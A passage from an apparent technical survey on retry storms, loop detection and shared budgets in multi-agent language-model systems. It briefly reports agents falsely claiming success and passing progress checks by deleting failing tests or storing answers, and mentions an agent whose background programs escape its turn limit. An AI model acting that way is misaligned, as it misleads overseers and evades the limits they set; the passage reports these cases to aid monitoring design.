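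A metastable failure can also be an oscillation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform, where a manager program put servers to sleep if they stopped sending regular signals and woke others to replace them. After some servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep at once, but the replacements took longer to wake, and by the time they were running, they were overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements are running, and proved, under simplified assumptions about overload, that it settles.

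In a survey by Huang and colleagues of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, retries sustained more than half of the failures, according to *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026).

### Three attempts at each of three layers

Retries multiply when each program in a chain of calls makes its own. Suppose an agent's software calls a gateway, the gateway calls a tool server, and the tool server calls a database, with each caller making up to three attempts. If the database is down, the tool server tries it three times before reporting a failure to the gateway. The gateway makes three attempts, so the database receives nine calls. The agent's software also makes three attempts, so the database receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls for one request.

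This number is a maximum. If each database call fails independently with probability *p*, another call follows only when all the earlier ones have failed, so the average number of calls is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶

That is 2 calls when half of them fail, 9.4 when 90% fail, and 27 when all fail. So retries add more load as they become less likely to work.

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) calculates a load of nine times normal for three services in a row, because only two of the three call another service. It also gives a formula for chains in which every service fails at the same rate. With three retries per layer and half of all calls failing, each layer multiplies the load by up to 1.875, and three layers multiply it by up to 6.6.

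Programmers can add layers of retries without noticing. Zhang and Wang point out that OpenAI's Python library repeats a timed-out request twice by default, so a program that uses it already has one layer of three attempts. The test software in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, retried up to ten times when it hit a rate limit and up to three times when a model's answer had the wrong format. If each of the four possible answers could be retried ten times, one decision could take 44 calls.

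### What does each remedy act on?

Engineers have five standard remedies, which act at different points between the caller and the service.

| Remedy | Acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential backoff | One caller's waiting time | Doubles the wait after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds |
| Jitter | The timing of callers relative to one another | Makes part of each wait random, so that callers do not return together |
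| Retry budget | The share of traffic that may be retries | Refuses retries above a limit, such as one for every ten first attempts |
| Circuit breaker | All calls to a failing service | Blocks them for a set time, then tries again |
| Load shedding | The requests that reach a busy service | Rejects some before doing any work on them |

Backoff and jitter change when retries arrive but not how many each caller may make. If new requests keep coming and every attempt fails, four attempts per request still add up to four times the load. Backoff and jitter work when the pause gives the service time to catch up. A retry budget, a circuit breaker or load shedding reduces the load directly but leaves some requests unanswered.

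Mehan and Saluja looked for these remedies in 200 popular open-source Python projects. They found 113 retry configurations in 23 projects. Only one configuration used jitter, and about 31% retried with no delay. Of the 73 configurations that specified a maximum, 44% allowed more than five retries. None of the projects coordinated retries between services. About a third of the projects where the search found no retry code did contain some, so these figures cover only the code it detected.

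They then simulated a chain of five services that each retried up to three times, with backoff and jitter. When three of the services failed 60% of their requests, the success rate was 41.5%, compared to 55.4% without retries. A circuit breaker and an adaptive budget, which shrinks as failures increase, did about as well as no retries.

This is weak evidence for the remedies. Neither clearly beat never retrying, and none of the scenarios tested the brief faults that retries are meant for. The loss from ordinary retries is also hard to explain. Each service could handle 1,000 requests a second and normally received 500. Retries raised the load by at most 34%, to about 670, so queues should not have filled, and a second attempt should have raised the success rate. One possible explanation is that the simulation counted every failed attempt, not just every failed request.

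*RetryGuard* (2025) describes a system for ordinary cloud software that suppresses retries when they do more harm than good. In a test on Amazon's cloud, the system made retry storms 98% smaller.

### A retry storm in a language model engine

Zhang and Wang produced a retry storm in a real system for serving language models. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one H100 graphics processor, using version 0.30.0 of vLLM, an open-source engine that schedules and computes a model's responses. A program acted as the callers and sent synthetic prompts of about 12,000 tokens each. A caller gave up after 120 seconds, waited between 0.25 and 3 seconds, and sent the same prompt again, up to three times.

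The engine could complete 2.78 calls a second. Calls first arrived at 60% of this capacity, then at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then at 60% again for 720 seconds. The burst left a backlog that would take 182 seconds to clear at full speed. With 40% of its capacity free afterwards, the engine should have cleared it in about 455 seconds.

The table shows what happened to calls that arrived in the 720 seconds after the pulse. Cancellation means the engine stops working on a call when the caller leaves.

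| Retries | Cancellation | Calls answered in the end | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 480–540 seconds |
| Off | On | 89–91% | After 360 seconds |
| On | Off | 0% | Not within 720 seconds |
| On | On | 13–15% | Not within 720 seconds |

With retries on and cancellation off, callers sent each request four times, so a load of 0.6 times the engine's capacity became 2.4 times its capacity. The engine completed work at 95–98% of capacity for most of this period, but the callers had already stopped waiting for the results. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also failed to recover with retries on but recovered with them off.

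### What do cancelled requests leave behind?

Cancelling requests that nobody was waiting for did not end the overload, and Zhang and Wang traced individual requests to find out why. The engine took requests in order of arrival, and the queue was about 120 seconds long, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its own deadline. The engine started to process the prompt but stopped when the caller left. The caller then sent another retry, which joined the back of the queue. During most of the 720 seconds, the engine completed calls at less than 1% of its capacity.

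Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens that the engine processed belonged to attempts it later cancelled. The engine could not always stop in time, because the graphics processor works in large steps and finishes any step it has started. Steps that could not be stopped in time accounted for between a quarter and a half of the wasted prompt work. A retry could not reuse the previous attempt's work, apart from a 2,000-token opening that all the prompts shared. Smaller steps reduced the waste and raised the share of answered calls from 13–16% to 21–24%, but service still did not recover.

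vLLM's standard counter also understated how busy the engine was. It adds a prompt's tokens only when the first word of the answer appears, so it missed a third to a half of the prompt tokens processed in these runs.

Whether the storm started depended on how the backlog compared with the timeout. All three models recovered despite retries after a smaller pulse that left 54 seconds of work. Two of the three recovered after another smaller pulse that left 107 seconds of work, close to the 120-second timeout. Zhang and Wang ran each of these tests only once per model, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

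### Which controls restored service, and at what cost?

Zhang and Wang then added several controls to a proxy, a program between the callers and the engine. One was a retry budget, which allowed one retry for every ten first attempts. Another, *coalescing*, connects a retry to the existing work if the engine is still processing the same call. The last column of the table covers calls that arrived at least two minutes after the pulse.

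| Control | Service recovered | Calls from the pulse answered | Later calls answered within 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget with cancellation | Yes | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late | 83–90% |
| Coalescing, with cancellation after 10 seconds | Yes | 100%, some of them late | 89% |

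The retry budget restored service by blocking retries, so it didn't help the callers caught in the pulse. Coalescing answered every call but made many callers wait. Coalescing is better for an agent that can't continue without an answer, while a live chat service may work better if it drops some calls and answers the rest promptly.

Combining controls can undo their benefits. Coalescing with immediate cancellation did not restore service, because the engine stopped the original work before a retry could join it. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds solved this. The proxy also refused more than 1,100 retries per run when it applied the budget before looking for existing work, and over half of those retries could have joined a call in progress.

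A limit of 100 requests in the engine's own queue restored service quickly, but only 41% of the calls from the pulse got an answer, fewer than with no control. A limit of 338, roughly what the engine could clear in 120 seconds, restored service in only half the runs. With a limit of 100 at the proxy, service recovered if the proxy sent the newest requests first, but not if it sent them in order of arrival. This supports Farahbakhsh and colleagues' point that the order in which a system handles work can determine whether it recovers.

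In these tests, new calls kept arriving on schedule however slow the engine was. Zhang and Wang did not test callers that wait for one answer before asking for the next, as agents usually do. At 2.78 calls a second, the engine can answer about 330 calls in 120 seconds. Fewer agents than that, with one call each, could not build a queue long enough to start this retry storm, but agents that launch many sub-agents could.

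### A hundred callers and fifteen requests a minute

Pandey and Singh (2026) encountered a retry storm in *ContinuityBench* while testing whether conversations survive a switch from one model provider to another. Their software held 100 conversations at once and simulated a failure of the main provider, so all 100 switched to the free version of Google's Gemini, which accepted only 15 requests a minute.

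Gemini accepted a handful of requests and refused the rest. The refused callers all waited exactly two seconds and then retried at the same moment. A hundred callers on this schedule send about 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The retries continued until the test software ran out of network connections and crashed.

No retry policy could have served everyone quickly, because even with perfect spacing, 100 requests at 15 a minute take six minutes and 40 seconds. Callers that can't wait that long need a second fallback provider or an early refusal.

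Pandey and Singh switched to exponential backoff with jitter and conclude that it is "necessary and sufficient" to prevent retry storms. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the successful runs also used a different fallback provider, Anthropic. With Gemini, the new settings would have left most callers without an answer. The settings allowed five attempts, with waits of about 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between them, so a caller would have given up after less than 20 seconds. Gemini would have accepted 15 requests in that time, or 30 if a new minute had begun. The random part of each wait was at most one second, so the callers would still have returned in tight groups.

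*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes the same event, not a second case, though it gives the retry interval as one second instead of two. It adds a small simulation with 100 callers and recommends a circuit breaker shared by all of them. In both accounts, ordinary code controlled when to retry.

### When the agent itself decides to try again

An agent can add another layer of retries above these. When its software runs out of attempts, the agent typically receives an error message as text. If it calls the tool again, every layer below starts counting from zero. With three layers of three attempts each, an agent that tries three times can cause 81 calls.

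Simple duplicate checks may not catch these new calls. Zhang and Wang's coalescing joins two requests only if they have the same identifier and the same settings. An agent that rewrites its request may ask for "third-quarter sales by region" instead of "Q3 regional sales", and its software will treat this as a new call. A check that compares the text will also miss the duplicate. Even for automatic retries, the version of OpenAI's library that Zhang and Wang tested sent no identifier unless the programmer added one.

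For actions such as payments, many services accept an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies repeated requests as the same operation so that the service carries it out only once. This works only if the agent retries with the original key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a request had timed out and that repeating it with the original key was safe. When the prompt showed no other key, GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid "candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in 10 of 40 trials, retried with the wrong one in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no such mistakes.

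Checking whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying also helps. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried after an unclear failure without checking often repeated actions that had already worked, and checking first made this less common. But each check is another request, which adds load if the service is already overloaded.

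Agents can also retry too little. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave five OpenAI models tasks in which a tool call failed because of a rate limit but would have worked if retried immediately.

| Error message | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A bare "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
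| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |

Most agents stopped when told they had reached a limit, and most retried when given no reason for the failure. An error message with no reason was best for a single agent but could be risky for a group. These agents had no clock and no way to pause, so any retry came as soon as they had written their next response. If 100 agents received that message from a service that was actually overloaded, they might all call it again within seconds.

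This remains a prediction, because these studies tested agents one at a time, without a shared overload. The experiments by Zhang and Wang and by Pandey and Singh involved real overload, but their callers followed fixed retry rules. None of this work shows what happens when many agents that make their own decisions depend on the same overloaded service.

One precaution is to let only one layer retry, either the agent or the software around it. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents recovered from all 102 brief failures of their working environment without help, so an automatic retry layer brought no further recoveries. For overload, it is better to let the software retry, because it can wait without using tokens, add jitter and share a retry budget with other callers. It would then need to return a clear message to the agent that trying again won't help yet.

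## How can a loop be detected when every agent looks busy?

Operators of ordinary software usually find failures through error alarms and *heartbeats*, which are signals that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the heartbeats stop, a monitor assumes that the program has crashed. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) recommends heartbeats for finding crashed workers, but notes that language models break the classical assumption that a failure is a crash. When a writer agent and a reviewer agent keep undoing each other's edits, both programs run normally and every save succeeds, so neither the heartbeat monitor nor the error alarm detects the loop.

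Agents' own reports of their progress are also unreliable. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, warn that capable agents may report success they have not achieved. The software around an agent can also misjudge its status. According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the coding-agent framework OpenHands marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call. A reviewer agent that writes "I'll wait for your next draft" would therefore be marked as finished.

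### Six steps between two versions

Suppose the writer and the reviewer disagree about one sentence in the report. Version A gives an exact sales figure, while version B says only that sales rose. Each agent keeps saving the version it prefers and explains why in new words every time. After each step, a monitor calculates a *hash* of the message and another of the file. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do.

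| Step | Agent | Reason in the message | Message hash | File | File hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer | Precision | 5e1 | A | c07 |
| 2 | Reviewer | Simplicity | b82 | B | 4fa |
| 3 | Writer | Readers want the number | 09d | A | c07 |
| 4 | Reviewer | The number is in a table | e36 | B | 4fa |
| 5 | Writer | A summary should stand alone | 71c | A | c07 |
| 6 | Reviewer | Tone | a4f | B | 4fa |

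All six messages have different hashes, so a search for repeated messages finds nothing, but the file's hash repeats at step 3. A single repeat may only mean that an agent undid a mistake, so a more cautious rule requires the same cycle to happen twice in a row. *TIDE* (2026), which measures loops in single agents, defines a loop this way. This rule would raise the alarm at step 5, after two more model responses.

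### Who is waiting for whom?

A *wait graph* has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to each agent it is waiting for. If every agent needs an answer from all the agents it is waiting for, a circle of arrows means deadlock. *SyncPlan* (2026), a system for coordinating agents on long tasks, searches for such circles at every time step and requests a new plan from its coordinator when it finds one.

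This works because waiting is an explicit command in SyncPlan's plans. If the writer only says in a message that it will wait for the reviewer to confirm a figure, the software draws no arrow. A wait graph would also miss the standoffs in *DPBench* where agents chose to wait without a circular wait. The graph can raise a false alarm if an agent needs an answer from only one of two colleagues, since the one outside the circle may still reply.

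The graph for the six-step trace has no lasting circle because both agents keep working. A design can rule out circular waits and still allow a livelock. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent that sends another a request goes to sleep, and the agent it asked wakes up and stops waiting for anyone else, so no circle can form. But two agents could still wake each other forever by answering every question with another question.

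### Repeated actions

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work alone. They count a step as part of a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

This rule raises false alarms about polling and retesting. An agent that checks a long job every minute will get "still running" many times, and a reviewer that reruns a test after each edit may get "passed" every time. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which searches an agent's code for missing limits before the agent runs, also has to filter out harmless loops, such as reading a long list page by page.

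The rule can also miss the six-step trace if the file system returns a new version number for each save, because then no result repeats. A rule that checks for identical steps in a row would miss it too, because the steps alternate. OpenHands flags an agent when the same action gives the same result four times in a row. *The cognitive companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) counts five such patterns among OpenHands's rules.

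A repeated action is a useful warning but a poor reason to stop a run. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of those without. A monitor that stopped every run at the first repeat would have ended the roughly 40% of looping runs that succeeded.

Detecting repeated calls doesn't stop an agent from looping. When Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B still proposed an old call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, and solved no more tasks. Training the model on examples of its own escapes from loops cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate stayed close to 25%. Qwen3-8B seems to have looped mostly because it couldn't solve the tasks. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

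### Repeated states

Hashing the shared state catches the two agents in the example because the hash depends only on the state they leave behind, not on what they say. Its main weakness is that small, irrelevant changes make a repeated state look new. If the file contains the time of its last edit, or the monitor includes in the hash a log that grows with every step, no hash will ever repeat. Edits by a third agent elsewhere in the project have the same effect if the monitor hashes the whole project at once.

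The remedy is to hash each file separately and leave out timestamps, version numbers and logs. Somebody has to decide what to leave out, because a monitor that ignores too much will give two different states the same hash and report a loop that doesn't exist.

Repeated states can also be part of good work. A programmer agent may try five fixes for a bug and restore the original file after each failure. The file returns to the same state five times, but the agent has ruled out five explanations. Checking for repeated states also misses runaway feedback, such as a report that gains a useless paragraph every round, because the report never returns to an earlier state.

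### Similar outputs

To catch loops in which the wording changes, a monitor can compare the meanings of messages, using the same kind of numerical representation that Ko and Geiping used for debates. In the six-step trace, it should compare each message with the same agent's previous message as well as with the other agent's reply. The similarity threshold for raising an alarm depends on the task, since "set the price to $40" and "set the price to $50" are close in meaning but may be two steps of a sensible search.

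In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on 1,575 recorded runs of a stock-market assistant made up of a supervisor agent, a search agent and a stock agent. In 57 runs, the agents repeated work without gaining anything or hit a limit on repeated calls. In the table, recall is the share of these 57 runs that a method found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The two approximate counts were calculated from the published percentages.

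| Method | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent calls between two components | 25 | 525 | 5% | 44% |
| Repeated sequences of calls | 50 | about 115 | 30% | 88% |
| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 | 16% | 91% |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 49 | about 30 | 62% | 86% |

Many of the false alarms about similar outputs came from share prices. The software classified long tables of prices for two companies as similar even when the prices differed in meaningful ways. Requiring a repeated sequence of calls before checking for similar outputs removed most of these errors.

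The combined method classified about 98% of runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified about 96% correctly. George and colleagues also chose the thresholds that worked best on these runs, so the method would probably do worse on new ones. If bad cycles were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report up to 98% accuracy at recognising abnormal runs, including cycles, in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. But they labelled a run as a cycle if any agent or tool ran more than once, which includes useful repetition, such as a reviewer running again to check a correction. A program can apply that label by counting calls, and such counts were among the most influential inputs to their detectors.

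Searching for repetition also misses agents that give up early. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried the combined method on 660 customer-service runs, most of which failed because the agent stopped too early. The method rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 67% of the time, compared with 72% for simply counting the steps and 50% for guessing.

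### Has the work moved forward?

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, adds a progress counter to the heartbeat. If an agent is supposed to be working but its counter has not risen within a set time, the server marks it as stalled. The specification recommends setting this time separately for each agent and type of task, because making an image can take much longer than writing a paragraph.

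But the agent's side reports the counter. If the writer and the reviewer each add one after every save, their counters keep rising throughout the six-step trace. The number of checks passed is a better measure, as with the 150-word summary, and it is safer if separate software runs the checks.

Even a good measure of progress can fall while agents are doing useful work. Suppose a program passes 40 tests, then 52, then 31 while an agent replaces a faulty module, then 48 and 61. An alarm triggered by any fall would interrupt the repair. It is better to raise the alarm after, say, three rounds without a new best result. This alarm would stay silent during the repair, but if two agents alternated between 52 and 49 passing tests, it would go off in round 4. It would also go off during a repair that took more than three rounds to reach a new best.

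Agents can also satisfy a measure without doing the work, for example by deleting the failing tests or writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers. Keeping the tests out of the agents' reach prevents the deletion, but not necessarily the stored answers. Several measures are harder to satisfy by accident than one, but someone then has to decide what to do when one improves and another gets worse.

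### Why a falling number may not prove that work will end

A proof that work will end needs a quantity that cannot fall forever, like the twelve open comments in the earlier example, which nobody could add to. A quantity that keeps falling isn't enough, because it may never reach zero. If a writer halves its distance from a target length each round, the distance goes from 100 words to 50 to 25 and so on without reaching zero. The proof works if the job ends once the distance is below one word.

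The quantity can also have two parts. Suppose a report has three unfinished sections, and finishing one may create any finite number of new comments. Each step either finishes a section or closes a comment, and no section reopens. The agents can finish a section only three times, and between those steps the number of comments only falls, so the work must end, though nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take. This proof fails if a comment can reopen a section.

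Open-ended tasks rarely have such a quantity. When agents must "improve the report" or "find promising research ideas", every good result can lead to more work, and there is no agreed point at which the work is done. A reviewer's quality score doesn't solve this, because it may vary from one reading to the next or keep rising by ever smaller amounts. A monitor can detect that progress has slowed, but it cannot prove that the agents will finish.

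### How early do the warnings come?

To be of much use, a detector has to recognise a loop before the budget runs out. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, tested warnings issued during runs. They used a multi-agent system with an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent to attempt 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The software checked for repeated or alternating actions, searches that found nothing new, and tool errors.

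Of the 67 runs that produced no usable answer, 56 had at least one warning, and stopping them at the first warning would have saved an average of 58% of their tokens. But 27 of the 98 runs with a usable answer also had a warning, so about a third of the warned runs would have been stopped wrongly. That may overstate the loss, because "usable" did not mean correct, and only 12 of the 30 usable answers that the researchers graded were right. They also tried using warnings to change the search strategy on ten questions, but only one warned run failed, which is too few to measure a benefit.

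Other detectors learn from past failures of all kinds instead of looking for loops. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a small network on recorded runs to estimate the risk of failure after each step. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, the network caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. In one run, a support agent kept repeating repairs to a phone without changing the network mode, and the warning came at step 13 of 20. When trained to predict failures further ahead, the network gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures. Two simpler detectors also caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended.

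A language model can also act as the monitor. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to read a team's log after every step and report the first mistake that caused the run to fail. It raised false alarms on 2.4% of good runs and identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted to do the same job without special training, raised false alarms on 43.2% of good runs. This approach may suit a livelock poorly, because it looks for a single mistake and each edit in the six-step trace is reasonable by itself.

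Khan and Khan tried to tell from a small model's internal signals whether it was looping, drifting or stuck. Their best detector scored 0.84 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but they had only 35 examples, labelled by an approximate method. Having a model check the agent's recent steps and offer guidance cut repetition by 52–62% on tasks prone to loops. On more structured tasks, such monitoring made no difference or did harm, so even a monitor that adds little overhead may not be worth running all the time.

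### Causing failures on purpose

Livelocks are too rare and irregular to wait for, so engineers can also test a monitor by *fault injection*, which means causing failures deliberately. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agent teams more than 29,000 times and dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged some of their messages. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign. The share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, because the receiving agent could still read it and carry on. These results show how much an error alarm can miss, but the researchers did not test loop detectors.

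Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes an experiment called MAS-FIRE that comes closer to a direct test of loop detection. Its fifteen faults include message cycles, message storms and broadcasts that multiply. Meiklejohn reports how well teams withstood the faults, but not how soon a monitor detected them. None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would give the writer and the reviewer conflicting instructions and count the steps between the first repeated state and the alarm.

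### When a warning comes too late

Some collisions happen so quickly that even a correct warning can't prevent them. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) compared warnings with planning on the NP-Bench benchmark. The warning system watched each agent's files and alerted an agent when another agent's change affected its work. The planner acted before any agent started. It gave separate files to agents working at the same time and merged a change to shared code before the work that depended on it.

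| Nine scripted scenarios | No coordination | Warnings | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined code merged and passed its check | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Merge conflicts | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Lines of wasted code | 54 | 49 | 0 |

Warnings worked as well as planning when one agent started after another had finished, because the later agent could still adapt. When agents edited at the same time, the warnings arrived after the conflicting code had been written and made no difference. With up to 32 agents rewriting one file, there were exactly as many conflicts with warnings as with no coordination.

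The perfect score for planning mainly confirms the planner's logic, because the scripted agents always followed the plan and Muku wrote the list of files for each task by hand. In five runs with Claude Opus 4.8, no agent edited a file that the plan had put off limits, which is some evidence that real models will cooperate.

In another live test, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while a second agent wrote code that used it. With planning, the combined program worked in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, all five with GPT-5-Codex and three of five with Claude Haiku 4.5. It never worked with warnings or with no coordination. But the plan described the new field exactly, while the warning was only that a colleague might be editing something. A detailed warning might have worked better, even if it came late.

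A late warning is less of a problem in a livelock than in a single collision. By step 5 of the six-step trace, the writer and reviewer have already wasted several edits, but an alarm can still prevent the rounds that would have followed.

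## Which limits stop a loop that spans several agents?

A limit on turns, time or money stops any work that goes on too long, so it can end a loop that no detector has recognised. To end a loop between agents, the limit has to count the work of all of them, but many limits count only one agent's work, or only one stretch of it before resetting to zero.

### What do agent frameworks limit?

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, carries out a *run*. The software calls the model and checks the response. If the response is a final answer, the run ends. If it asks for tools, the software runs them, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. If it hands the task to another agent, the software switches to that agent and continues the run. Each model call, together with any tool calls it leads to, counts as one turn.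 If the run exceeds the maximum number of turns, it stops with an error.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* lists similar limits in the frameworks LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph. According to LangChain's documentation, turning off its limit may cause an infinite loop. Programmers can also set a time limit for individual tools in OpenAI's toolkit. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists cost limits among the controls in the Claude Agent SDK.

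| Limit | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum turns or iterations | Calls to a model | One turn that starts hundreds of paid tool calls |
| Recursion limit | Steps through a workflow | Steps in another workflow that restarts this one |
| Timeout | Elapsed time | A fast loop that spends a lot before time runs out |
| Spending cap | Tokens or money | A cheap loop that runs for weeks |

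A team needs several limits because each one misses some loops. For example, a daily cap of a few dollars might not have stopped the slow nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux.

### Twenty turns each, without end

A turn limit on each agent doesn't stop a loop between agents if the counter restarts at every hand-off and each agent hands over before reaching its limit. Suppose the writer and the reviewer may each take 20 turns, and each uses three turns per visit to read the file, change it and hand over. After 100 visits the pair has taken 300 turns, but the counter has never passed 3.

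The table compares this rule with two others for the same pair.

| Rule | When the pair stops |
|---|---|
| 20 turns per visit, restarting at each hand-off | Never |
| 20 turns per agent for the whole task | After 38 turns, when the writer has none left |
| 40 turns for the task, whoever takes them | After 40 turns |

The first rule doesn't apply to ordinary hand-offs in OpenAI's toolkit, because the second agent works within the same run and adds to the same turn count. But the maximum covers only one run, so if the reviewer is a separate program that starts a new run of the writer for every comment, each comment allows another full set of turns. The same happens if every incoming message starts a new run.

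*When Agents Do Not Stop* describes a nested version of the problem, in which an evaluator calls an agent, rejects its work and calls it again. A cap on the agent's turns limits each attempt, but the evaluator can ask for any number of attempts.

### One budget for the whole task

The alternative is a single budget for the whole task, shared by all the agents. The software keeps one count of remaining turns outside the agents and deducts one for every model call that any agent makes for the task. This count is a progress measure that falls with every turn, so the team must eventually stop, though it may not have finished the task.

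The second rule in the table works for a fixed pair, but not for a team that can grow. If every agent may take 20 turns and start two sub-agents, a hierarchy with five levels has 31 agents and can use 620 turns. Under a travelling budget, the turns an agent gives its sub-agents are subtracted from its own. If it has 35 turns left and gives 15 to a sub-agent, it keeps 20. A restarted agent must get only the turns its predecessor had left, because otherwise a crash would renew the team's budget.

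Deadlines need the same treatment. The main agent in the Kimi Code example gave its helpers a two-hour limit when the whole task had 40 minutes. Software that passed on the remaining time, less a reserve for merging the results, would have prevented this.

A spending limit is harder to share than a turn limit, because nobody knows the exact price of a model's response until it is complete. Suppose a team has $10 left and five agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 and starts a call that costs $4, so the team spends $20. This is the same kind of conflict as a lost update. The software can prevent it by reserving the maximum price of each call before the call starts. Two agents then reserve $4 each, and the software refuses the other three because only $2 remains. If a call costs only $1, the software returns the other $3 to the balance.

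One busy agent could still use up the whole shared budget, so each agent also needs its own smaller limit. The software also has to count work that continues after an agent has stopped. For example, Ash handed its monitoring job to two background programs, which a limit on Ash's turns would not have stopped.

### Searching code for missing limits

A programmer can look for missing limits before running an agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* defines an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps "without an effective termination condition". The path must also do something costly or make the stored state grow, for example by lengthening the message history. Its program for finding such loops, IAL-Scan, works on Python code in these steps:

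1. It translates the code into a common list of loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits. It does this for eight frameworks, so that different commands for the same action look alike.
2. It draws a graph of which step can lead to which. The graph includes connections that only the framework makes, such as a workflow rule that sends work from one agent to another.
3. It searches the graph for groups of steps that can lead back to themselves. It keeps those that a user's request can reach and that could be costly, and drops harmless loops.
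4. It works out what controls the repetition, such as a fixed count, a model's answer, a tool's result or an error.
5. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A limit on one agent inside the path is not enough, and neither is an exit that depends on what a model writes.
6. GPT-5.5 reads the relevant code and removes likely false alarms.

The second step matters because many of these loops don't look like loops in the code. In LangGraph, a programmer may declare in one place that the model's step leads to the tool's step, and in another that the tool's step leads back to the model's. LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of the 68 loops the researchers confirmed.

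One confirmed loop was in an example assistant that NVIDIA published. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model produces usable text or requests a tool. If the model keeps returning empty answers, the conversation keeps growing and the operator pays for it on each call.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 GitHub projects. Its graph search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then read the code for each report and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, the loop did have a limit, such as a framework's default of three iterations, but IAL-Scan missed it. Seventeen of the confirmed loops were unlimited retries, 16 were unlimited tool calls, and 14 were conversations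 between agents with no limit on turns.

This precision doesn't measure how many loops the program missed. To look for misses, the researchers gave the same search to the coding agent Codex and to GPT-5.5 without their tool, and found seven more loops. They checked only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285, so 47 is the minimum number of affected projects. The filter's results also varied between runs. In two repeats on the same candidates, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

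The researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, so the count covers programs that could run without limit, whether or not they ever did. The count also excludes any lack of progress that the code doesn't reveal. If the writer and the reviewer share a limit of 1,000 turns, IAL-Scan reports nothing, although the pair could spend all 1,000 undoing each other's edits.

### Hop limits on internet packets

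The internet has long used a limit that travels with the work. Each packet of data carries a number, called the time to live in IPv4 and the hop limit in IPv6. Each router reduces the number by one before forwarding the packet. If the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally sends an error message to the original sender.

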